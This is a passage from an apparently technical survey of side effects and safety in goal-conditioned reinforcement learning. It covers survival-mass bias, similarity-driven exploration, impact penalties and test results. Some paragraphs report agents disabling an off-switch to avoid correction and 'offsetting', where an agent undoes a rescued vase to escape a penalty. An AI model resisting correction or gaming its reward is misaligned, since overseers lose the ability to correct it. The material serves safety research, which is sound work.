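The error can reverse the agent's ranking of two actions. A humanoid robot might be able to reach its goal either by lunging, which gets it there at step 6 but makes it fall after step 20, or by walking carefully, which gets it there at step 41 and lets it stay. The true value of the lunge is $0.99^5 - 0.99^{20}$, or 0.133, and that of the walk is $0.99^{40}$, or 0.669, about five times as much. Dividing by the survival mass raises the lunge's estimated value to 0.731 and leaves the walk's at 0.669, so a robot trained on these estimates would lunge.

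Li and colleagues describe two results of the bias. In "unsustainable goal reaching", the agent reaches its goal and then falls, collides or overshoots, so its route causes harm just after success. The other result, "catastrophic failure bootstrapping", can stop the agent from learning the task at all. Early in training, the agent falls constantly, so its records fill with short episodes that end in failure. The algorithm treats the states just before each fall as good examples of reaching something, and the policy learns to produce more of those states.

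Bortkiewicz and colleagues had already reported the first of these behaviours. Their simulated humanoid "flings" itself towards the goal and falls immediately after reaching it, although the best policy would be to run there and remain. On seven of their tasks, even the best agent spent less than half of each episode at the goal. They suspected that the agent was not optimising the actor's objective effectively. The analysis by Li and colleagues suggests that, in tasks where a fall ends the episode, the actor may instead be optimising its score quite well while the score itself is wrong. A more powerful network would not remove this error, because it is in the examples.

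### Putting the survival mass back

Li and colleagues propose two corrections. One multiplies the InfoNCE loss for each recorded action by that record's survival mass, so a future cut off after 10 steps counts for about a tenth as much as a long one. The other adds $\log Z$ to the score the actor maximises.

An action with mixed results shows why the algorithm needs both. Suppose that half the time the action leads to the lunge and the fall, and half the time the robot wanders safely and never reaches the goal. The true value is half of 0.133, or 0.067. The standard algorithm averages the rescaled values, 0.731 and 0, and gets 0.365. Weighting the loss by $Z$ gives the safe future more influence, as it should, and lowers the estimate to 0.113.

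The estimate of 0.113 is still too high, and training the critic further would not lower it. The critic learns a distribution over goals that adds up to 1, so it can represent how the surviving part of the future is divided among goals but not how large that part is. Multiplying 0.113 by the average survival mass, $Z = 0.591$, gives the correct value of 0.067. Because the critic's scores are logarithms, adding $\log Z$ to them does this multiplication. Adding $\log Z$ without the weighting would give 0.216, more than three times the true value.

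If an action always leads to the same future, weighting the loss doesn't change the estimate. With weighting alone, the estimate for the robot that always falls after its lunge would stay at 0.731. Only the $\log Z$ term would lower it to 0.133.

The agent has to estimate $Z$ for actions it is only considering, so Li and colleagues train a small third network on yes-or-no examples. For each example, the algorithm draws a random number of steps from the discounted distribution and records whether the agent survived beyond it. The average answer is the survival mass. The method's only safety information is one bit per step, which marks whether the step ended in failure.

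They considered treating failure as one more outcome for the critic to predict, which would also have preserved the missing weight. But many different actions would lead to the same failure state, which complicates choosing negative examples, and nobody would command the agent to fail.

In their tests, the $\log Z$ term mattered more than weighting the loss, consistent with the theory. On one humanoid task, the standard method kept the robot at its goal for an average of 14 out of 1,000 steps. Weighting the loss raised this to 28, the $\log Z$ term alone raised it to 289, and the two together raised it to 297. Each average comes from three training runs, and the difference between 289 and 297 is within the variation among runs. The corrected method also had a higher average time at the goal than the standard method across all 12 of their simulated tasks.

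A fall still lowers the corrected value only because a fallen robot is not at its goal, so risking a fall can be worthwhile if the alternative is slow enough. If the careful walk took 250 steps instead of 41, its value would be 0.082, and a robot with perfectly corrected estimates would choose the lunge at 0.133. Li and colleagues fix the coefficient of $\log Z$ at 1 because the derivation requires it. They do not present it as a way to trade speed against safety, though a larger coefficient generally lengthened survival in their tests.

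The estimate of $Z$ also depends on the state and action but not on the goal. It measures how long the agent tended to survive across all its records. An action that is usually safe can therefore have a high survival mass even if it is dangerous on the way to a particular goal.

For side effects, the larger limit is that the correction covers only failures that end the episode. A robot that breaks a vase carries on, so its future is as long as before and its survival mass does not change. Li and colleagues state that their method does not directly address safety costs of this kind. An engineer could make the correction apply by programming the simulator to end the episode when the vase breaks, but she would first have to anticipate that the robot might break it.

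### Similarity to the goal

The calculations so far assume that the critic's embeddings represent probabilities accurately. Early in training they do not, yet some agents behave purposefully long before they first succeed. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024) describes a robot arm that received no rewards, only one observation of a block in the left-hand bin. The contrastive algorithm always commanded this observation as the goal. The arm learnt to move its hand, then push the block, then pick it up, all before it had ever put the block in the bin. The researchers wrote that they lacked a clear theoretical understanding of why the method explored so well.

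Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, offer an explanation. They assume that training aligns the embedding of each state and action with the average embedding of the states that follow:

$$\phi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s_f}[\psi(s_f)],$$

where $s_f$ is a future state drawn from the discounted distribution. The actor maximises $\phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(g)$. Substituting the assumption into this score gives

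$$\phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(g) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\left[\psi(s_t)^{\top}\psi(g)\right].$$

The right-hand side has the form of an ordinary reinforcement-learning objective in which the reward for being in state $s$ is $\psi(s)^{\top}\psi(g)$. Bastankhah and colleagues scale all embeddings to length 1, so this reward runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the state resembles the goal in the critic's representation. Under the assumption, the agent in effect maximises the total similarity between the states it visits and its goal. No one specifies this reward by hand, and it changes as the critic learns.

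The theorem predicts that an agent will head for a state that merely looks like the goal to its critic. Bastankhah and colleagues tested this in Four Rooms, a simulated maze of four connected rooms. They fixed the embeddings of a small patch in the top-right room to match the goal's. The agent then visited that room much more often than in an unaltered run. Even in episodes where it reached the true goal, it frequently detoured into the patch on the way.

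The patch experiment shows that similarity drives the agent, but not that such errors arise in normal training, because the researchers planted the false resemblance by hand. In another test, they moved the agent's starting position closer to the goal at several points during training and left its embeddings unchanged. The agent went to the nearest region of high similarity, even where a shorter path led straight to the goal. The critic had learned this misleading resemblance during training. Both tests took place in a small maze that contained nothing the agent could damage.

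The result matters for safety because approving a goal does not determine which states the agent will seek. A supervisor may approve "box by the window" after checking every detail of that state. If the critic has learnt a similar embedding for a box on the radiator, the robot may take the box there first. This detour would be harmful, and because it saves no time, the supervisor could not predict it by working out the shortest path.

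Similarity also directs the agent towards places it has not explored. At the start of training, the embeddings are nearly identical, so almost every state looks like the goal. Bastankhah and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that training on a region without the goal reduces its states' similarity to the goal to zero. The agent therefore leaves explored areas for unexplored ones, until it finds the goal and the states along the successful path become similar to it. When they gave a simplified agent a goal that did not exist in the maze, it eventually covered the entire maze and then wandered at random. If an owner asked for something impossible, the agent could search a real flat in the same way.

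The search is at least narrower than one driven by novelty. In another version of the maze, the researchers added a third dimension along which the agent could move freely, but kept the start and the goal on the floor. After 300,000 steps, the single-goal agent had visited about 40% of the 1,331 cells, compared with about 65% for an agent rewarded for novelty. The floor has only 121 cells, so the single-goal agent had entered more than 400 cells that it had no need to visit. In a furnished room, that would create many opportunities for exploration harm.

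The theorem's scope depends on the alignment assumption, which Bastankhah and colleagues derive only in two idealised cases. In the first, the recorded paths never share a state, and training makes each action's embedding identical to those of all the states that follow it. A robot that goes through the same doorway every day would not meet this condition. In the second, the embeddings spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. The average of the future embeddings then points in the same direction as $\phi(s,a)$ but is much shorter, by a factor of about 64 for the 64-dimensional embeddings in their experiments. The shorter length does not affect the theorem, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.

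Real training will satisfy the assumption only roughly, so the similarity reward is best read as an approximation of what the agent pursues. A supervisor could still use it by computing $\psi(s)^{\top}\psi(g)$ for a sample of states before letting the robot move and looking for unwanted states with high scores. Bastankhah and colleagues also altered the embeddings to steer the agent away from a room. Both uses require somebody to know which states are unwanted, and the similarity scores would not reveal a vase that stands between two harmless states.

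## Formal penalties for side effects

Several researchers have tried to prevent side effects without anyone having to know in advance which states are unwanted. They leave the agent's task as it is and subtract a penalty for changing the world, using a formula that doesn't refer to vases or any other specific object.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, build such a penalty from two parts. The baseline $s'$ is a state to compare the world with, such as the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure $d$ turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a number. At each step, the agent receives

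$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the task reward and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

The penalty must still allow tasks that require irreversible actions. Krakovna and colleagues compare a robot that breaks a vase on the shortest path across a room with one that breaks eggs for an omelette. A ban on irreversible actions would forbid both. A penalty can deter a robot from breaking the vase, since going around it takes only a little longer, and still allow breaking the eggs if the reward for the omelette is large enough.

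### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure deviation by how easily the agent can get from one state to another. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_{\pi}(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_{\pi}(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.904, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With $\gamma_r = 1$, distance does not matter, and $R$ is the highest achievable probability of ever arriving.

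Some earlier methods looked only at whether the agent could return to a single baseline state. The penalty in that case is $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, and it reaches its maximum with the first irreversible action. An agent that has broken one vase can break 99 more at no extra cost. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

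If the agent breaks a vase, it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole, which raises the average loss and therefore the penalty. Because of the maximum with 0, easier access to some states cannot make up for losing others.

In a small grid world, a box blocks the agent's way. To take the shortest path, the agent has to push the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box sideways and can still move it later. Both pushes are irreversible in the strict sense, because an agent that pushes the box back ends up on the other side of it. The older penalty is the same for both pushes, so the agent takes the shortest path. Relative reachability penalizes the corner push more because it makes more states unreachable, and the agent takes the longer path.

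The formula is still not very sensitive to the amount of damage. In a room with 100 vases and no discounting, breaking one vase makes half of all possible states unreachable. Breaking a second rules out a further quarter, and so on, so the total penalty for breaking all 100 is less than twice the penalty for the first. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value and learning those weights from human feedback. That would help, but it would also bring back the human judgement that the formula was supposed to replace.

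### The choice of baseline

A penalty that uses the starting state as its baseline can penalise the agent for changes it did not cause. In Krakovna and colleagues' "Sushi" test, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, who eats it. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which it can do equally quickly with or without touching the dish. Under relative reachability with this baseline, eating the sushi counts as a loss of reachable states, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. On a scale from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the wanted one, the penalised agent scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

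The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase that will otherwise fall off the end of the belt and break. The vase is broken in the inaction baseline, so a rescued vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. The agent can avoid these penalties by taking the vase off the belt, collecting the reward and then putting the vase back, which is called "offsetting". With discounting, an agent with the relative reachability penalty did this and scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98.

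The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing for the latest step only. The agent is then penalized for each change only once, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. However, this baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is already part of the baseline. The remedy is to simulate forward from both the actual state and the baseline state, with the agent doing nothing further, and compare the outcomes. This requires a model of the environment, and the experiments used a perfect one.

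With this baseline, relative reachability did well on all three tests. However, Krakovna and colleagues chose $\beta$ separately for each penalty and each world, picking the value that scored highest on a performance function the agent never saw. This is a fair way to compare designs, but an owner who had such a function could simply use it as the reward.

Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Measured against that crash, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilt anyway.

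### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) assume in *Conservative Agency* that designers make mistakes and then correct them. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, its designers can rewrite the reward function, but a new reward function won't repair an expensive machine the robot has already smashed. The agent should therefore preserve its ability to pursue the correct objective, even though nobody has specified that objective yet. Turner and colleagues suspect that the ability to achieve one goal is correlated with the ability to achieve many others. If so, an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will probably also preserve its ability to pursue the correct one.

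Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which may be random. For each one, the agent learns $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$, the most reward it could collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The penalty compares the chosen action with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

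The agent then maximises

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The division expresses the change as a share of everything the agent could have achieved by waiting. It also gives $\lambda$ an upper limit of 1 in the test worlds, where reaching the goal ends the episode and with it every auxiliary reward. The penalty for finishing is then $\lambda$ and the task reward is 1, so the agent never finishes if $\lambda$ is above 1.

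The absolute value means that the penalty also applies when the agent becomes more capable. Turner and colleagues chose it to discourage the agent from resisting correction. If doing nothing would lead to a shutdown, disabling the off-switch would increase the agent's ability to achieve almost anything, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply. The disadvantage, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, is that the absolute value also makes it harder for the agent to make changes that people want.

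Turner and colleagues tested the method on five small grids, each with one bad outcome to avoid. The agent could jam a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable an off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or stop a pallet on its way to a person. They also changed the design choices one at a time. The full method, which had a perfect model of the environment, avoided all five outcomes:

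| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Rescued vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Without a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Penalty on losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
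| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass every test if it used their baseline and the absolute value, so the table mostly compares design choices. More surprisingly, five random auxiliary reward functions (the standard set had 30), none written with crates in mind, were enough to keep the crate out of the corner. This supports the idea that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals are correlated, at least on small grids.

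*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) returns to a penalty that counts only losses. It averages the decreases in several learned value functions, using stepwise inaction as the baseline. The off-switch test suggests that counting only losses could leave an agent free to avoid correction.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) derives a similar incentive from a simpler idea. A broken vase matters because somebody may later want the agent to put flowers in it. The agent should therefore get a reward for leaving the world in a state where it could still complete other tasks.

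Each possible future task $i$ is to reach a goal state $g_i$. If the best policy needs $N_i(s)$ steps to get there from $s$, the task's value is $V_i(s) = \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{N_i(s)}]$. The extra reward is

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i(s),$$

where $F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$. Krakovna and colleagues make every state an equally likely goal. The factor $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that, which treats $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the next task begins at any given step.

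On its own, this reward encourages interference. If a person eats the sushi, the agent can no longer complete any task that involves sushi, so it takes the dish away. The remedy is a filter. The algorithm imagines a second agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start of the episode. Both agents set off for the goal, and the future task pays only once both have arrived:

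$$V_i(s, s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))}\right].$$

If the person would have eaten the sushi anyway, the imagined agent can never complete a task involving the sushi. The real agent then gets no reward for that task whatever it does, so it gains nothing by saving the sushi.

Krakovna and colleagues prove that the filtered reward never creates an incentive to interfere in a deterministic environment. By their definition, an extra reward creates this incentive if, with no task to do, some policy would earn more of it than the baseline policy. No policy can earn more of the filtered reward than the baseline, because $\max(N_i(s), N_i(s'))$ is never smaller than $N_i(s')$. In these environments, the filtered reward also creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

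Randomness is harder to handle. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a person will enter the room and knock over the vase. The agent should let that happen, but it should not break the vase itself in the other nine cases. To tell these cases apart, the algorithm would have to compare the agent's actions with what the same person would have done on the same day. A simulator can replay the same random events, but Krakovna and colleagues do not know how to do this outside a simulator.

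The paper also argues against the stepwise baseline. In its example, an agent has to go to the shop, and if it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase indoors. With the stepwise baseline and a simulation of delayed effects, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the default outcome includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Comparing with the start of the episode instead gives it a reason to close the door.

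This choice brings back the risk of offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues propose to remove that risk by rewarding the agent for as long as its task remains done. A goal-conditioned agent that learns to reach its goal and stay there is already rewarded this way.

In their tests, Krakovna and colleagues compared the future-task reward with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. They calculated the future-task reward exactly where they could, and also estimated it with a neural network. The "coin" worlds require the agent to collect two or three coins without leaving boxes in positions from which it cannot recover them. The figures are unwanted events per episode after training:

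| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no filter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, exact, with filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, network, no filter | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, network, with filter | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

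The exact method ran out of memory on the three-coin world, even though it is a small puzzle. The network could handle the puzzle but left about a third of the side effects in place.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, object that all these methods consider only the agent's own future abilities. An agent that carries a shared tool around for its whole shift has lost no ability, but everyone else has to wait. They give the acting agent a final reward based on how well others can do in the state it leaves behind:

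$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\, \alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\, V(s').$$

Here $r_1$ is the agent's own reward, each $V$ is a possible value function for somebody else, and the coefficients $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much weight the agent gives to itself and to others. In a variant, $\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$ replaces $V(s')$, so the agent loses reward for leaving others worse off than at the start but gains none for helping them. The objection is good because an owner mainly wants the vase kept for her own use. But the method needs a distribution over what other people value, which random goals cannot supply.

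### Attainable utility preservation in SafeLife

Small grids have few states and usually only one thing to damage. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a game with billions of states where an agent can disturb patterns of living cells just by walking past. The agent's task was to create grey cells or remove red ones. Its reward ignored green cells, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed them.

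A random reward function over billions of states would take far too long to learn, so Turner and colleagues generated a simpler one. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. They trained a network on the images it collected to compress each view of the game into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to maximise it. A new agent then trained on the real task for 3.9 million steps, with a penalty for changing how much of that reward it could obtain. They raised $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.1 over this period so that the agent could learn the task before the penalty became heavy.

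Turner and colleagues compared the results with those of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained without a penalty:

| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green cells | higher | 28% |
| Remove cells | about equal | about 75% |
| Create cells, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 111% | 39% |

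Turner and colleagues also compared attainable utility preservation with a cruder method, which penalizes the agent for every cell that differs from its starting value. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), the paper that introduced the game, had already tried a penalty of this type, partly because it does not require simulating what would otherwise have happened. On two of the static tasks, the cruder penalty caused fewer side effects than attainable utility preservation but earned less reward. On the task where cells appear at random, it usually left the agent with no reward, so the advantage of attainable utility preservation is clearest in a world that changes by itself.

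Some of the results do not fit the theory well. If the method works by preserving many goals, more auxiliary goals should help, as they did on the small grids. In SafeLife, one auxiliary goal worked well and four or eight worked worse, which surprised the researchers. They had no firm explanation but still suspect that values are strongly correlated across reward functions. The weight also had to be chosen carefully, because the agent became more cautious with a final $\lambda$ of 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values.

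In the main comparison, the agents were tested in the same environments they had trained in. In separate runs, the agent faced a new environment in every episode, and the penalty still reduced side effects. The penalty cannot prevent harm from exploration, because it acts only on a policy that is already learning the task. In a standard run, 1.1 million of the 5 million steps pass before any penalty applies. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can still make harmful mistakes during training.

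*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright, 2020) replaces the formula with a second agent that learns only to avoid side effects. The main agent is penalized for choosing actions that the safe agent would be unlikely to choose. A safe agent trained on one SafeLife task could guide agents on other tasks without retraining, and it did about as well as a direct penalty. But the researchers trained the safe agent using SafeLife's measure of side effects, so someone had already decided what counted as damage.

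### A vase with six states

In all these tests, a person wanted the agent's task done, but an agent that chooses its own goals may aim for the vase to be broken. The example below is a calculated illustration, not a result from any of the papers.

A robot can stand in three positions, and a vase is either whole or broken, which makes six states. The robot can reach all six while the vase is whole, but only three once the vase is broken. Without discounting, the relative reachability penalty for breaking the vase, compared with doing nothing, is therefore $3/6 = 0.5$.

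Suppose that the goal "vase broken" gives a reward of 1 and the robot incurs the penalty of 0.5 once, with weight $w$. Breaking the vase then yields a net reward of $1 - 0.5w$, so the robot breaks it if $w$ is below 2 and does better by leaving it alone if $w$ is above 2.

If the vase is replaced with an egg that is raw or cooked, there are again six states, cooking the egg makes three of them unreachable, and the penalty is again 0.5. No value of $w$ allows one of these actions and prevents the other, so a robot that refuses to break the vase will also refuse to cook the egg.

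Krakovna and colleagues could distinguish the vase from the omelette because a designer had given the omelette a large reward. A goal-conditioned agent can't do this, since every goal it sets itself has the same reward. Somebody could rate the goals, but that would mean checking them. The usual way of setting the penalty's weight makes the problem worse. In the future-task experiments, Krakovna and colleagues used the highest weight that still allowed the agent to complete its task. If the task is to break the vase, a weight set this way will be just low enough for the agent to break it.

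The same penalty is much more effective against harmful routes than against harmful goals. In the earlier example of the box by the window, the path through the vase had a value of 0.914 and the path around it 0.895. The difference is about 0.02, so any $w$ above about 0.04 makes the robot go around. For weights between 0.04 and 2, the robot avoids the vase when its goal is to move the box, but still smashes the vase when its goal is to smash it. This kind of penalty limits the damage done in pursuit of a goal, but it is not a check on the goal itself.

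### Using the values an agent already has

A goal-conditioned agent learns most of what these penalties require. Andrychowicz and colleagues describe a value function $Q^{\pi}(s,a,g)$ that estimates how well the agent would do at any goal. Reachability is nearly the same quantity. A policy that arrives at step $k$ and stays has a value of $\gamma^{k-1}$, and the reachability of the goal is $\gamma^k$ when no policy is faster. In principle, the agent could sample $n$ goals and compute its own penalty:

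$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max\big(Q(s,\varnothing,g_j) - Q(s,a,g_j),\, 0\big).$$

Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2018 that an agent could learn policies for reaching a set of distinct states and use them to compute a side-effect penalty. The network in their 2020 paper comes closest to this. One part of it represents the current state and another the goal, and the value is their inner product, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. This is almost the design of a contrastive critic. But the agent optimized an ordinary task reward, and the network was used only to calculate the extra reward for future tasks. No published work seems to compute a side-effect penalty from the critic of an agent that pursues its own goals, though the search for such work was not exhaustive.

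A contrastive critic would not fit the formula without changes. Its probabilities describe an average of the agent's policies and add up to 1 whether or not the vase is whole. Breaking the vase moves probability from states with a whole vase to states with a broken one, but turning left instead of right also moves probability between states. The penalty would therefore apply to ordinary movement as well as damage. An accurate penalty requires a separate estimate, for each goal, of what the agent could achieve if it tried.

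Even with a better critic, a penalty that preserves the ability to reach random goals also preserves the ability to reach harmful ones. In the six-state example, three of the states that the penalty keeps within reach contain a broken vase. Suppose the robot could also bolt the vase permanently to its shelf so that nothing could break it. There are then nine states, three each for a loose vase, a bolted one and a broken one. While the vase is loose, the robot can reach all nine. After bolting or smashing it, the robot can reach only three, so the penalty is 0.67 for either action, even though one protects the vase and the other destroys it.

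This is reasonable if a person will correct the objective later and might want the vase moved. If the robot picks its own next goal, the penalty keeps the vase intact for now but leaves the robot able to break it later.

### Bonuses for changing the environment

Impact penalties also conflict with a common way of helping agents explore. Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, reward the agent for actions that change its surroundings:

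$$r^{\text{RIDE}} = \frac{\lVert \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t) \rVert_2}{\sqrt{N_{\text{ep}}(s_{t+1})}}.$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is a learned representation of the state, not the action embedding in a contrastive critic. It is trained through two networks, one that predicts the next representation from an action and one that predicts the action from two successive representations. This training does not encourage it to record features that the agent cannot influence. The bonus is the distance between successive representations, divided by the square root of the number of visits to the new state in the current episode. The division stops the agent from repeatedly earning the bonus by moving back and forth between two states.

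In a maze of connected rooms, the trained agent received an average RIDE bonus of 0.049 for opening a door, 0.018 for moving forward and 0.007 for turning. Two other exploration bonuses, one based on novelty and one on prediction error, were roughly the same for all three actions. The RIDE bonus also stayed high after 100 million frames of training, when the other two had almost vanished.

The bonus is useful because agents often have to change something, such as by opening a door, to reach new areas. Raileanu and Rocktäschel trained agents without any task reward for 50 million frames on ten-room mazes, with a new layout each time. The agent with the RIDE bonus could explore every room, while agents trained with three other methods got only as far as the fourth, third and second rooms. A strong enough penalty on change would discourage agents from opening the doors they need to go through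 to explore.

The conflict is mildest for changes that the agent can easily undo. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli prove a limit on how much such a change can alter the total auxiliary reward the agent can attain. With their discount factor of 0.97 and auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1 per step, opening or closing a door, if either takes a single step, alters that total by at most 1, out of a possible 33. An agent could therefore receive the bonus for opening doors and incur very little penalty.

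For the vase, the two incentives oppose each other. Smashing it is a large change under the agent's control, so the representation is likely to register it. If smashing the vase earns a bonus of $c$, the robot in the six-state example will smash it even without a goal whenever $w$ is below $2c$. If the broken vase is also its goal, the weight needed to stop it rises from 2 to $2 + 2c$. Raileanu and Rocktäschel recognise the danger and suggest that future algorithms should distinguish desirable from undesirable impact, but the RIDE bonus measures only the size of a change.

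## Simulated agents whose goals nobody checked

The theory so far suggests that an agent will sometimes run into hazards if it has no penalty for side effects and nobody has checked its goals. Researchers have run such agents in simulated worlds and described what happened.

### Self-chosen goals on a grid, a lake and a hill

Åström and colleagues compared agents that picked their own goals, under each of the three selection rules, with conventional agents that learned from the environment's built-in reward. For each method, they trained eight agents for 2 million steps on Cliff Walking, four for 1 million steps on Frozen Lake and eight for 10 million steps on Mountain Car.

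On Cliff Walking, the self-directed agents were at first worse than the conventional agents at avoiding the cliff, but they settled on the best path slightly sooner under all three selection rules. The researchers scored both kinds of agent with the built-in reward, which combines the penalties for steps and falls, so the results do not show how many extra falls there were.

The self-directed agents learned to avoid falls even though they weren't penalized for falling, probably because a fall sent them back to the start and made the trip longer. If a fall had put them next to their goal instead, they would presumably have learned to jump off the cliff.

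Åström and colleagues also measured how often the agents succeeded with each cell in turn as the goal. The average levelled off at 38 of 48 cells, or about 79%, which is the maximum because the ten cliff cells are unreachable. This average would be a misleading measure of safety because it counts each cliff cell as a failure. If those cells were reachable, an agent that learned to stand on the cliff would score higher.

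On Frozen Lake, the average success rate soon stabilized, but success at individual goals rose and fell sharply during training. The researchers could not tell whether the agents were forgetting what they had learned or the slippery ice was responsible. Success at individual goals was also unstable on Mountain Car, which has no randomness. This points to forgetting or some other fault in training. In this version of Mountain Car, a car on a track between two hills earns 10 points for reaching the lower summit and 500 for the higher one. The conventional agents reached the higher summit in two of eight runs, and in one of those they learned to do so more consistently. The self-directed agents reached it sooner but did not retain the ability. Their average success over a sample of goals was still rising slowly.

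This instability weakens any approval based on a single test. A robot that carries the box past the vase safely on Monday may have lost the skill by Tuesday if it goes on practising other goals. Åström and colleagues measured success rather than safety, so they did not observe such a case directly. Still, their results give an owner good reason to stop the robot's training before she tests it.

Their design also ends each episode as soon as the agent reaches its goal, so it can't reveal damage that happens just afterward, such as the robot's arm hitting the vase as it swings back.

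### Reaching the goal and then falling

Li and colleagues gave their agents up to 1,000 steps per episode and let them continue after reaching a goal. The environment assigned the goals, which were positions to reach. No goal was harmful in itself, so the results concern harmful ways of reaching them.

The researchers used 12 tasks. In Point Goal and Car Goal, a simple wheeled or sliding robot moves among obstacles, hazard zones and moving objects called gremlins. A new goal appears whenever the robot reaches the old one, and the episode ends if the robot runs into any obstacle, hazard zone or gremlin. The other ten tasks use a four-legged robot, the "ant", or a humanoid, and the goal stays fixed. The episode ends if the robot falls or, in the "pitfall" tasks, if it enters a hazard zone.

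Li and colleagues tested deep-network contrastive reinforcement learning with and without their survival-mass correction, which restores the weight of the future that a failure removes. They trained each version five times on every task and tested it in 128 parallel copies of the environment. The uncorrected agents often reached a goal but failed soon afterwards. One simple robot collided with a moving obstacle after arriving, an ant arrived too fast and overshot into a wall, and other ants and humanoids fell over immediately.

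Three measures separate arriving from staying safe. Time at goal is the number of steps the robot spends in the goal region, survival is the number of steps before a failure or the time limit, and coverage is the percentage of episodes in which the robot reaches its goal at least once. Each entry gives the average without the correction, then with it:

| Task | Time at goal | Survival | Coverage (%) |
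|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 1.9 → 2.0 | 555 → 632 | 81.6 → 83.0 |
| Car Goal | 2.2 → 2.4 | 465 → 550 | 74.2 → 79.7 |
| Ant Goal | 276.8 → 684.0 | 422 → 911 | 87.2 → 81.0 |
| Ant H-Maze | 390.6 → 413.0 | 587 → 796 | 58.3 → 54.0 |
| Ant Cross Maze | 215.6 → 314.5 | 426 → 785 | 56.1 → 46.0 |
| Ant Big Maze | 122.1 → 370.5 | 300 → 768 | 62.4 → 51.8 |
| Ant Big Pitfall | 116.8 → 452.0 | 295 → 821 | 72.9 → 62.7 |
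| Ant Hardest Pitfall | 108.5 → 348.1 | 491 → 847 | 41.8 → 51.3 |
| Humanoid Goal | 22.2 → 266.4 | 146 → 386 | 60.9 → 78.5 |
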